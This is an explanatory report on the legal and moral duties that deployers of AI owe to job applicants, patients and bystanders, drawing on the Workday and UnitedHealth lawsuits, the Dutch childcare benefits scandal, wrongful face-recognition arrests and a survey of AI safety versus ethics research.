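# Duties of care owed by deployers of AI to the people their systems affect

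## Who deploys AI, whom does it affect, and what is a duty of care?

Most people encounter artificial intelligence through a deployer, an organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital whose software reads scans, an employer whose software ranks job applications, a benefits office, or a company with a chatbot on its website. The developer is the firm that builds or supplies the model or an application made from it. A company that runs its own model is both developer and deployer. An affected person is anyone whose interests the system's output or action helps or harms, even if they never use the system or know it exists.

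A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause certain kinds of harm to certain people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to patients. The duty matters for AI because contracts mainly protect the people who sign them. Companies in the AI business mostly divide liability among themselves by contract, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary of a July 2026 statement on English law by the industry-led UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. But an applicant whom an AI tool ranks last normally has no contract with the firm that built the tool.

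### From model developer to rejected applicant

*AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, describes networks of organisations that contribute models, datasets and other parts to a finished AI product. The chain for a CV-screening tool can be fairly short. A model developer trains a general language model. An application developer licenses the model, adds a method for scoring a CV against a job description, and sells the result as a feature of recruitment software. An employer buys the software, turns the feature on and decides what happens to applicants whose uploaded CVs get low scores.

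A model's developer knows how it designed and trained the model and decides when to change it, but it may not know that the model now ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues that developers of foundation models, the large models that other firms adapt to many uses, generally cannot see how an integrator customises the model or how a deployer then uses it. BSA's members have an interest in keeping developers' duties narrow, but *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), by the law firm Enyo Law, gives much the same account and adds that no actor sees the whole chain. A developer can still have a good deal of influence over uses it cannot see. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, points out in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* that a developer's early decisions may shape how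 a model operates once someone deploys it.

More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, a company in the middle of the chain. Workday is defending *Mobley v. Workday* in a federal court in California, where job applicants allege that its AI features discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on the company's November 2026 filings, describes three disputed features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Workday told the court that two different companies built them, using different training data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

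That is a defendant's argument, and no court has ruled on it, but it describes the employer's powers fairly well. The employer chooses whether to use a score, sees the application alongside it, and can overrule it. But the employer usually can't see inside the model or repair it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that some firms dealing directly with customers will not have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Brown wants information passed down the chain so that deployers can meet their legal responsibilities, and problems reported back up to the supplier best placed to fix them.

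How much the employer controls also depends on how it obtained the tool. Brown distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that call another firm's model through a programming interface, and systems that a supplier builds or adjusts for one customer. An employer with an in-house system can retrain it, while one that pays per request to use another firm's model can often do little more than change its instructions or stop using it. Hospitals face the same problem. In Brown's medical example, one company makes a voice-recognition model, a second builds it into a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer, and an NHS hospital buys the tool to use on its patients.

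Of everyone involved, the applicant sees the least. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday argued that the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim should therefore be broken up, because for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The matching outcomes also suggest that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software played a part in it. It is also hard for them to investigate further. The legal news service Law360 reported that by June 2026 a judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over.

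The court has so far accepted that applicants to many different employers may share a common injury. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed collectively on a preliminary basis. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes the court's description of that injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". The court is due to hear Workday's request to undo that step on 9 March 2027.

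### Who counts as a deployer

A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024) called the distinction between developer and deployer "the billion-dollar question in AI governance", because supply chains built on foundation models blur it. Legislators in the European Union and Colorado distinguish the two roles differently.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) defines a deployer as any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Earlier drafts called this role the "user" (Yesiltuna, 2026). That would have made an employer the "user" of a tool for screening job applicants and left no obvious name for the recruiter who operates it.

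The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT". The bill doesn't define "deploys", so who counts as a deployer depends almost entirely on what "covered ADMT" means. ADMT, or automated decision-making technology, processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that someone uses in a decision about an individual. It is "covered" only if it materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

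Some examples show how far apart the two definitions are. "Provider" is the EU's word for developer.

| Situation | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| An employer buys a ranking tool and rejects people partly on its scores | Deployer | Deployer |
| An employer builds the same tool for its own hiring | Provider and deployer | Deployer only |
| An employer uses a model solely to summarise CVs for a recruiter, with no score or ranking | Deployer | Outside the act |
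| A shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions | Deployer | Outside the act, if nobody intends or markets it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids them |
| A warehouse runs an AI-guided robot that injures a visitor | Deployer | Outside the act |

Almost any organisation can be a deployer under the EU definition, although most of a deployer's duties under the Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Colorado's definition is narrower and covers only those who use AI in one kind of decision. Hospitals and other bodies subject to the federal health privacy statute are also exempt from most of the Colorado act, except when they hire staff.

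Both laws address firms between the original maker and the deployer that change what a system is for. Suppose a consultancy turns a general chatbot into a CV ranker and sells it to employers. In Colorado, the consultancy becomes a developer, and the chatbot's original maker no longer counts as one for that use. In the EU, the consultancy is a "downstream provider", meaning a firm that builds a model, its own or another's, into an AI system. From here on, this report uses "deployer" in the broader European sense, except when discussing Colorado's act.

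### Three kinds of affected person

Some affected people are users, such as a patient who types symptoms into a health chatbot or a recruiter who reads a ranked list of candidates. Users generally know that a system is there, and they can question an answer or stop asking. They have often accepted terms of service, though that acceptance may mean little.

Other people, such as job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants, are the subject of a decision. An organisation takes their details and gives them an outcome, perhaps without mentioning that it used software. If they are turned down, they at least know which organisation to ask about it.

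Bystanders have had no dealings with the deployer before the harm and have not been asked to agree to anything. They include a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot and someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime while answering a stranger's question. The categories can overlap. An applicant interviewed by a chatbot, for example, is both using the system and awaiting its decision.

Legal texts tend to merge these groups or cover only some of them. The supply chain that Whittaker describes ends with "users" and "affected third parties", which groups the applicant with the pedestrian. Colorado's act gives rights to "consumers", a term its drafters extended to employees, job applicants and anyone else whose access to an opportunity is being evaluated. These are all people about whom decisions are made, and the act gives bystanders no rights. EU legislators noted in the AI Act's preamble,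 reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer*, that using a system may affect people other than the deployer, but the Act's list of definitions does not include "affected person".

### Negligence and the snail in the bottle

When there is no contract, the main route to compensation in English law is negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty of care. Its modern form comes from a case about a bottle of ginger beer, which a friend bought for May Donoghue at a café in Paisley, Scotland, in August 1928. The dark glass hid the contents, and she had already drunk some when the decomposed remains of a snail came out with the rest. She alleged that she suffered shock and severe gastroenteritis. Donoghue had no contract with anyone because she had not bought the drink, so she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, in negligence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest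 court, decided the appeal in 1932 as *M'Alister (or Donoghue) (Pauper) v Stevenson*, which lawyers shorten to *Donoghue v Stevenson*.

A claimant must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. The Lords dealt only with duty. Lord Atkin reasoned that a person must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that would foreseeably injure a "neighbour", meaning "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have them in mind. From this he drew a narrower rule that a manufacturer owes the consumer reasonable care against injury to life or property if it sends out goods to reach the consumer as they left the factory, with no reasonable possibility of anyone examining them on the way. The Lords held by three votes to two that Donoghue had a case to argue.

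Donoghue would still have had to prove breach, causation and damage. To prove breach, she had to show that Stevenson had fallen below the standard of a reasonable manufacturer. She alleged that he had no effective system for cleaning bottles and left them where snails could get in. She also had to show that this carelessness caused her illness, which Stevenson blamed on her own poor health. The illness itself was the damage, since the law gives no claim for carelessness that harms nobody. After Stevenson died, the parties settled in 1934 without a trial, so no court ever found that the bottle had contained a snail.

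Lord Buckmaster, one of the dissenting judges, endorsed an earlier opinion's serious worry that a manufacturer liable to the public for every bottle might face claims it could neither investigate nor insure against. Neither of the other judges in the majority expressly adopted Atkin's neighbour principle, and lawyers at first read the case as a rule about manufacturers. The principle later became the foundation of negligence law across common-law systems, including those of England and the United States, in which judges develop much of the law through decided cases.

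The case gives some help to an applicant ranked by the CV tool, because an employer can hardly say that it did not have its own applicants in mind. The employer can also test the tool on sample CVs before relying on it, whereas the café owner could not see through the dark glass. The chance to test may also affect whether the developer owes the applicant a duty. Discussing *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, a New York case about a defective car, Atkin remarked that a buyer's chance to examine the goods might make the relation between manufacturer and eventual user too distant for a duty to arise.

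Atkin's rule for manufacturers concerned injury to life or property, but a rejected job applicant loses the chance of a wage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Negligence law is much slower to compensate it than to compensate injury or damage.

### Common-law, statutory and moral duties

The duty in *Donoghue* is a common-law duty, which means that judges created it, and the injured person can enforce it by suing for damages. A legislature creates a statutory duty, and the text of the statute determines who owes it, to whom, and who may enforce it. The applicants in the Workday case rely on statutes, including the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Some statutes give the affected person no claim. Under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, for example, only the state attorney general can enforce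 the new duties, though people keep any rights to sue they already had.

A moral duty may exist where the law imposes none. An employer that lets software discard applications unread may wrong the people who wrote them without breaking any law. Atkin acknowledged that the law cannot give everyone injured by morally blameworthy conduct a right to demand relief. Below, "duty of care" on its own means the common-law duty, and the other two duties are named in full.

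### Aligned with whom?

Developers also try to prevent harm through alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its designers or users intend. This definition leaves open whose aims should prevail when people want different things. Suppose an employer asks a hiring tool to cut 2,000 applications to 20 by finding candidates who resemble its current staff. A well-aligned tool will do this, but it may not give an applicant with an unusual career the fair reading of her CV that she wants.

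The EU definitions raise the same difficulty. The European Commission's text defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A tool can therefore perform well in the Act's sense and still treat applicants badly. The two sides' interests often coincide, since neither gains when software misreads a qualification. A developer can also build in limits for the applicant's benefit, such as a bar on using age, but applicants ordinarily have no part in choosing them.

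## What harms do deployed systems cause, and would better alignment have prevented them?

Four well-documented cases help to separate malfunction from the harm that a system causes while working as its deployer intended: an American algorithm that picked patients for extra care, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, arrests of people whom face-recognition software had wrongly matched to a suspect, and a health insurer's tool for predicting how long elderly patients will stay in a nursing facility. Better alignment would clearly have helped the patients in the extra-care case, but it would have changed little for the Dutch parents or the people arrested. Whether it would have helped the insurer's patients depends on facts that the parties still dispute in court.

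Deployed systems can cause harm in three ways. A system may fail to do what the deployer wanted, like the sepsis-warning model from the software company Epic that missed most cases at one hospital. It may do what the deployer wanted at the affected person's expense. Or the organisation may misuse output that is acceptable in itself. Alignment work targets systems that fail their designers or users. It can restrain a deployer with harmful aims only where the developer has built in limits that the deployer can't switch off, and it does little to help when officials treat a rough estimate as conclusive.

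Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals called AI alignment: reliably carrying out the task that people set, avoiding outputs that create or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use the system, and preventing a very capable future AI from pursuing its own goals and taking control. All four cases are arguably failures of the second, social ideal, because it covers the institution around the model as well as the model. But an ideal that broad doesn't help us decide whether to fix the software or the institution, so we use "alignment" in its narrower sense here.

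Alignment researchers mostly study language models and agents, which take instructions and choose among many possible actions. Their usual methods, such as training on human ratings of answers or testing for deception, hardly apply to a system that only outputs a score. The extra-care algorithm and the Dutch model were statistical predictors that turned a person's records into a number, and face-recognition software measures how similar two images are. The methods apply far better to chatbots, including those at issue in lawsuits over users' suicides. Someone has to choose what a scoring model predicts, which data it uses and what happens to people with high scores, but only the first of these choices looks much like an alignment problem.

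### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as specially trained nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, and many organisations use software to fill them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates at the time, such tools sorted about 200 million Americans a year.

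The algorithm used a patient's past insurance claims, but not race, to predict their medical costs over the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Cost served as a stand-in for need because sick people tend to cost more to treat. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to treatment, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

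The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and white patients. Whether it failed depends on what the hospital wanted. If the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing. If it mainly wanted to hold down spending, the algorithm did roughly what it wanted, and Black patients were harmed as a result. The hospital had some reason to care about spending, because its contracts for the patients in the study gave it a financial stake in their costs. Still, it seems more likely to me that the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients than that it deliberately rationed care, since the programme's stated purpose was to help people with complex needs.

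The developer's response supports that view. After the researchers shared their results, the developer confirmed them on a national set of 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers to test a new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Under that version, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

Alignment researchers would recognise the original mistake, because much of their work concerns systems that pursue a measurable stand-in for what people want. A developer used to thinking this way might have asked early on what cost was standing in for. But the repair needed no new technique, only a different target and someone who could compare data on costs, diagnoses and race. A count of illnesses is also an imperfect target, because it misses undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a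 doctor.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle up later, so mistakes on the forms are common. From 2013 the tax administration scored applications with a model trained on past correct and incorrect ones. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no explanation of why a score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It called this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

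Families were ruined mostly by what happened after selection. If officials found a defect, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, they could demand the whole year's benefit back. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The administration refused many of them a payment plan because it had labelled them deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the results an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

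The model did not select everyone who was harmed. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies that they suspected of fraud and stopped payments to the agencies' customers as a group, so it is hard to say how much of the harm began with the model's scores.

The case fits two of the three causes. The model did broadly what the tax administration wanted, which was to find applications worth checking, but in a way that disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality. The administration then misused the results by treating paperwork errors like fraud. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the parents it still selected would have faced the same demands. A more accurate model might have made things worse by finding more missing signatures. Alignment research could have improved even less in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system,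 which raised debts or fraud findings largely by fixed rules.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police compared a dim still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs, and the software returned an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams. The state police marked their report, in capital letters, as an investigative lead and not a positive identification. A Detroit detective put the picture into a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the video and chose Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

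Prosecutors dropped the case. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition match, or only on a match and a line-up that followed directly from it. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Detroit police arrested one of the eight, Porcha Woodruff, for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the victim had not described a pregnant woman.

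These are mainly cases of misuse. A program that searches a database for the most similar faces will often return somebody even if the culprit isn't in it, so a wrong candidate doesn't necessarily mean the program malfunctioned. Detroit's police chief said in 2020 that the software alone would fail to solve a case at least 95% of the time.

The software's errors matter too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for White ones when comparing pairs of photographs. Better accuracy would therefore prevent some of the harm. Developers could also make a program return nothing when an image is too blurred or the best match is weak. But these are improvements in testing and product design, whereas Detroit's new rules address the decision that led to Williams being jailed.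 Officers may also check a match less carefully as the software improves.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US health programme for older people. UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest sellers of these plans, and naviHealth, which manages members' care after they leave hospital. A naviHealth tool called nH Predict compares a new patient with about six million earlier patients in its database and estimates, among other things, how long the new patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

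Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) recounts the family's case that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members are suing the company, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth Group denies this but accepts, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), that Lokken had the fractures, that he or someone acting for him appealed, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial.

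UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) contains the company's fullest description of nH Predict. According to the memorandum, the tool helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. About 1,500 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) review continuing stays and can approve more care but can't refuse it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on the tool.

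But the company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. This gives the estimate some influence even if no doctor looks at it, because an earlier review creates an earlier chance to stop payment. Some evidence suggests a stronger influence. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom naviHealth projected 16.6 days in 2019. The patient's lawyer said that the denial came on day 17. This is only one patient, and the events came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, but it is what one would expect if staff treated the estimate as a limit.

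The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict in reports about the case comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only around 0.2% of patients appealed. These figures don't establish what share of all denials were wrong. That share could be much lower than 90%, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, since many patients are too ill or tired to appeal.

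Official figures cover a different decision, whether to approve a request to admit a patient to a facility in the first place. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined these requests using June 2024 data from 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves.

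| Figure | What it measures | Why it is not nH Predict's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% reversed | Appealed denials, as alleged in the complaint | Almost nobody appealed, and those who did may have had stronger cases |
| 1.4% denied in 2019, 12.6% in 2022 | UnitedHealthcare's first decisions on nursing-facility admission, from the Senate subcommittee | It concerns admission, not length of stay, and the company was changing several procedures at once |
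| 97% reversed | Appealed naviHealth denials of admission, from AHA | UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for admission reviews in May 2023 |

The 97% figure makes it harder to blame the software alone. If UnitedHealth's account of May 2023 is right, insurers reversed almost all the appealed denials issued by naviHealth's reviewers, and nH Predict played no part in those denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) offers two explanations for the similar 95% figure across all insurers. Insurers may routinely refuse care that they should approve, or they may reverse denials on appeal because losing at the next stage, before an independent reviewer, would hurt their plans' public quality ratings.

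Senate staff were similarly cautious about what caused the rise in denials, calling the data troubling whether the decisions came from "predictive technology or human discretion". But they found that UnitedHealthcare was testing another tool in early 2021 that sped up reviews and increased denials. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In December 2022, a working group at the company discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials early or to refuse care to people who were unlikely to object, and a more accurate model would help with either.

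nH Predict could therefore belong under any of the three causes. If its estimates were poor, the system failed. If they were sound and managers turned them into limits, the organisation misused them. And if UnitedHealth wanted the tool in order to pay for fewer days, it did what the deployer wanted at the patients' expense. Alignment work in the narrow sense would help only with poor estimates. Even a perfect estimate of the typical stay is a bad limit, because about half of similar patients will need longer than the median. Past stays may also be a poor guide to need, much as past cost was, if insurers cut some of them short.

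### What the UnitedHealth case can still decide

The court may never rule on most of this. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed the majority of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract-based claims continue, and they depend on UnitedHealthcare's written statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The plaintiffs can win by showing that the company broke that promise, without showing that nH Predict was inaccurate. The judge will not decide whether UnitedHealth took reasonable care.

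In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its makers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce its internal AI review board's records on the tool, but it does not have to produce the source code, data or underlying medical guidelines. The court expressly left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

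The plaintiffs now also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they would have paid less had they known about the tool. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

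No court had certified the case as a class action when UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Both dates may change because the court asked the parties in September to propose new deadlines. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, according to Potter.

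### Why incident counts do not give a rate of harm

Four cases can illustrate causes, but they can't show how common each cause is. Incident databases are the obvious place to look for that. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that gathers news reports automatically. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300 a month.

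One source thus counted more incidents in a month than the other did in a year. The difference reflects how they collect and group reports more than what happened in the world. Neither source sets a fixed size for an incident, so a database can count the Dutch scandal, which affected tens of thousands of families, as one incident and Williams's arrest as another. Our World in Data (2026) describes the AI Incident Database's total as covering events in which AI "caused or nearly caused harm", so some entries have no victim. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes a faked video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls among its notable examples. According to the same page, the database's editors keep revising the totals for past years.

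Calculating the rate of incidents also requires knowing how often AI is used. The number of recorded incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If the use of AI doubled in that time, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth, but if use grew by only 20%, incidents per use rose by nearly 30%. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many times hospitals, employers and police forces used AI in either year. The rate of wrongful arrests per facial recognition search is also unknown, because many police departments do not publish how many searches they run.

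Press attention also distorts the reports. Journalists are more likely to hear about a dramatic arrest than about a slightly lower score, and more reporters now cover AI than did a few years ago. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by type and severity, because the volume of reports makes human review increasingly impractical.

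The people missing from the counts matter most for deployers' duties. Patients whom the cost-based algorithm passed over received no refusal that they could complain about. Researchers found the pattern only because a hospital let them compare thousands of records. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) calls incident databases "piecemeal" and argues for giving outside researchers structured access to companies' records of how their systems behave in use. Such records could supply some of the missing counts of uses. To find the harm, researchers would also need to know what happened to people after the system produced its output, and the deployer usually holds that information.

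## Does the focus of alignment research leave affected people unprotected?

Deployers hold most of the records that would show whom their systems harm, but researchers choose what to study. The field of AI safety tries to prevent harm from AI and includes most work on alignment. Its critics say that it studies models and neglects the people subject to them, and they often contrast it with AI ethics, which studies discrimination, privacy and unaccountable decisions. Counts of published papers support the critics' description of AI safety, though less strongly than the headline figures make it appear. The counts can't show that affected people are unprotected as a result, because people can lack protection even from harms that researchers have studied thoroughly.

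### The charge against safety research

An early version of this criticism appeared in The Conversation, a site for commentary by academics, as Britain prepared for its 2023 AI safety summit. The author complained that talk of alignment presents AI companies as protecting users from rogue machines, when the same companies build systems that may do harm.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses long-term dangers but object to how some philosophers rank risks. These philosophers multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives that would be lost, including those of future generations. By that method, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as much as ten billion deaths, more than the number of people now alive, and would outweigh any benefits scandal. Müller and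 Spielkamp add that worrying about extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business.

The objection to the arithmetic is fair, but it doesn't apply to everyone in the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls it an oversimplification to assume that all safety researchers are committed to this kind of reasoning, or that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

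Another complaint is that alignment researchers rarely explain what they are aligning models to. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a rater likes better, and a job applicant is unlikely to be among the raters. Some of this result comes from the sampling, since the search began with four papers that include the founding work on learning from human preferences. Smart and colleagues also argue that the field's technical focus, and its framing of misaligned AI as a threat to human survival, help developers and deployers evade accountability, but their review doesn't test that claim.

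### What 69,290 conference papers show

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and their data also bear on the broader charge. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A model assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. A second pass dropped papers that treated ethics or safety as a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded the methods and evidence in these papers.

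Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. The two fields worked very differently:

| What the paper does | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
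| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 0.8% amounts to about 17 papers in six years. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Few dealt directly with the disasters that critics accuse the field of dwelling on. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on controlling uncooperative AI, deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Some of the other work may help prevent such disasters, but most of the field's papers at these conferences are about the models themselves.

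Part of the contrast with ethics follows from the study's definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and safety as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Each paper can belong to only one class. A paper showing that alignment training makes a chatbot treat speakers of African American English worse would be about a safety method, but its main subject would be harm to a group, so it would probably count as ethics. Silva and Oduro did find papers of this kind, and all of them count as ethics. Under these rules, we would expect most ethics papers to mention harm to people, and the safety figure is low partly because the study classes papers about such harm as ethics.

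The reliability class removes more work from the safety count, because it holds research on making narrow or already deployed models dependable, which many people would call safety. Roytburg and Miller, who had earlier sorted many of the same papers, used a broader definition of safety that covers such work. Of the 1,882 papers they had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% in the safety class and 31% under reliability. Silva and Oduro also leave out journals. Obermeyer and colleagues' work on the extra-care algorithm, one of the best-known studies of a deployed system, appeared in *Science* and so counts for neither field.

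Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their finding about where race research belongs follows partly from how the papers were labeled, and they offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One check, how often safety papers mention race, isn't independent, because it depends on which papers count as safety. The other two are more convincing. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. But these checks cover only race, so they don't show how either field treats benefit claimants or patients in general.

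The figures on deployed systems and audits are stronger evidence, because nothing in the definition of safety stops a researcher from testing a safeguard in a working hospital. The way papers were sorted between the two fields also can't explain the low totals, since only about 3.4% of the papers in both fields combined draw on deployed systems. Ethics researchers have neglected some of the subjects that matter most to a person whom a system has turned down. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 70 were mainly about contesting decisions and obtaining recourse, 31 about explanations for affected people, and 25 about AI in the public sector. The critics are right that safety researchers rarely study deployed systems, but most ethics researchers at these conferences don't study them either.

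### What AI companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues compared research by five AI companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the 9,439 generative AI papers they collected, dated January 2020 to March 2025, as research on safety or reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment and model testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

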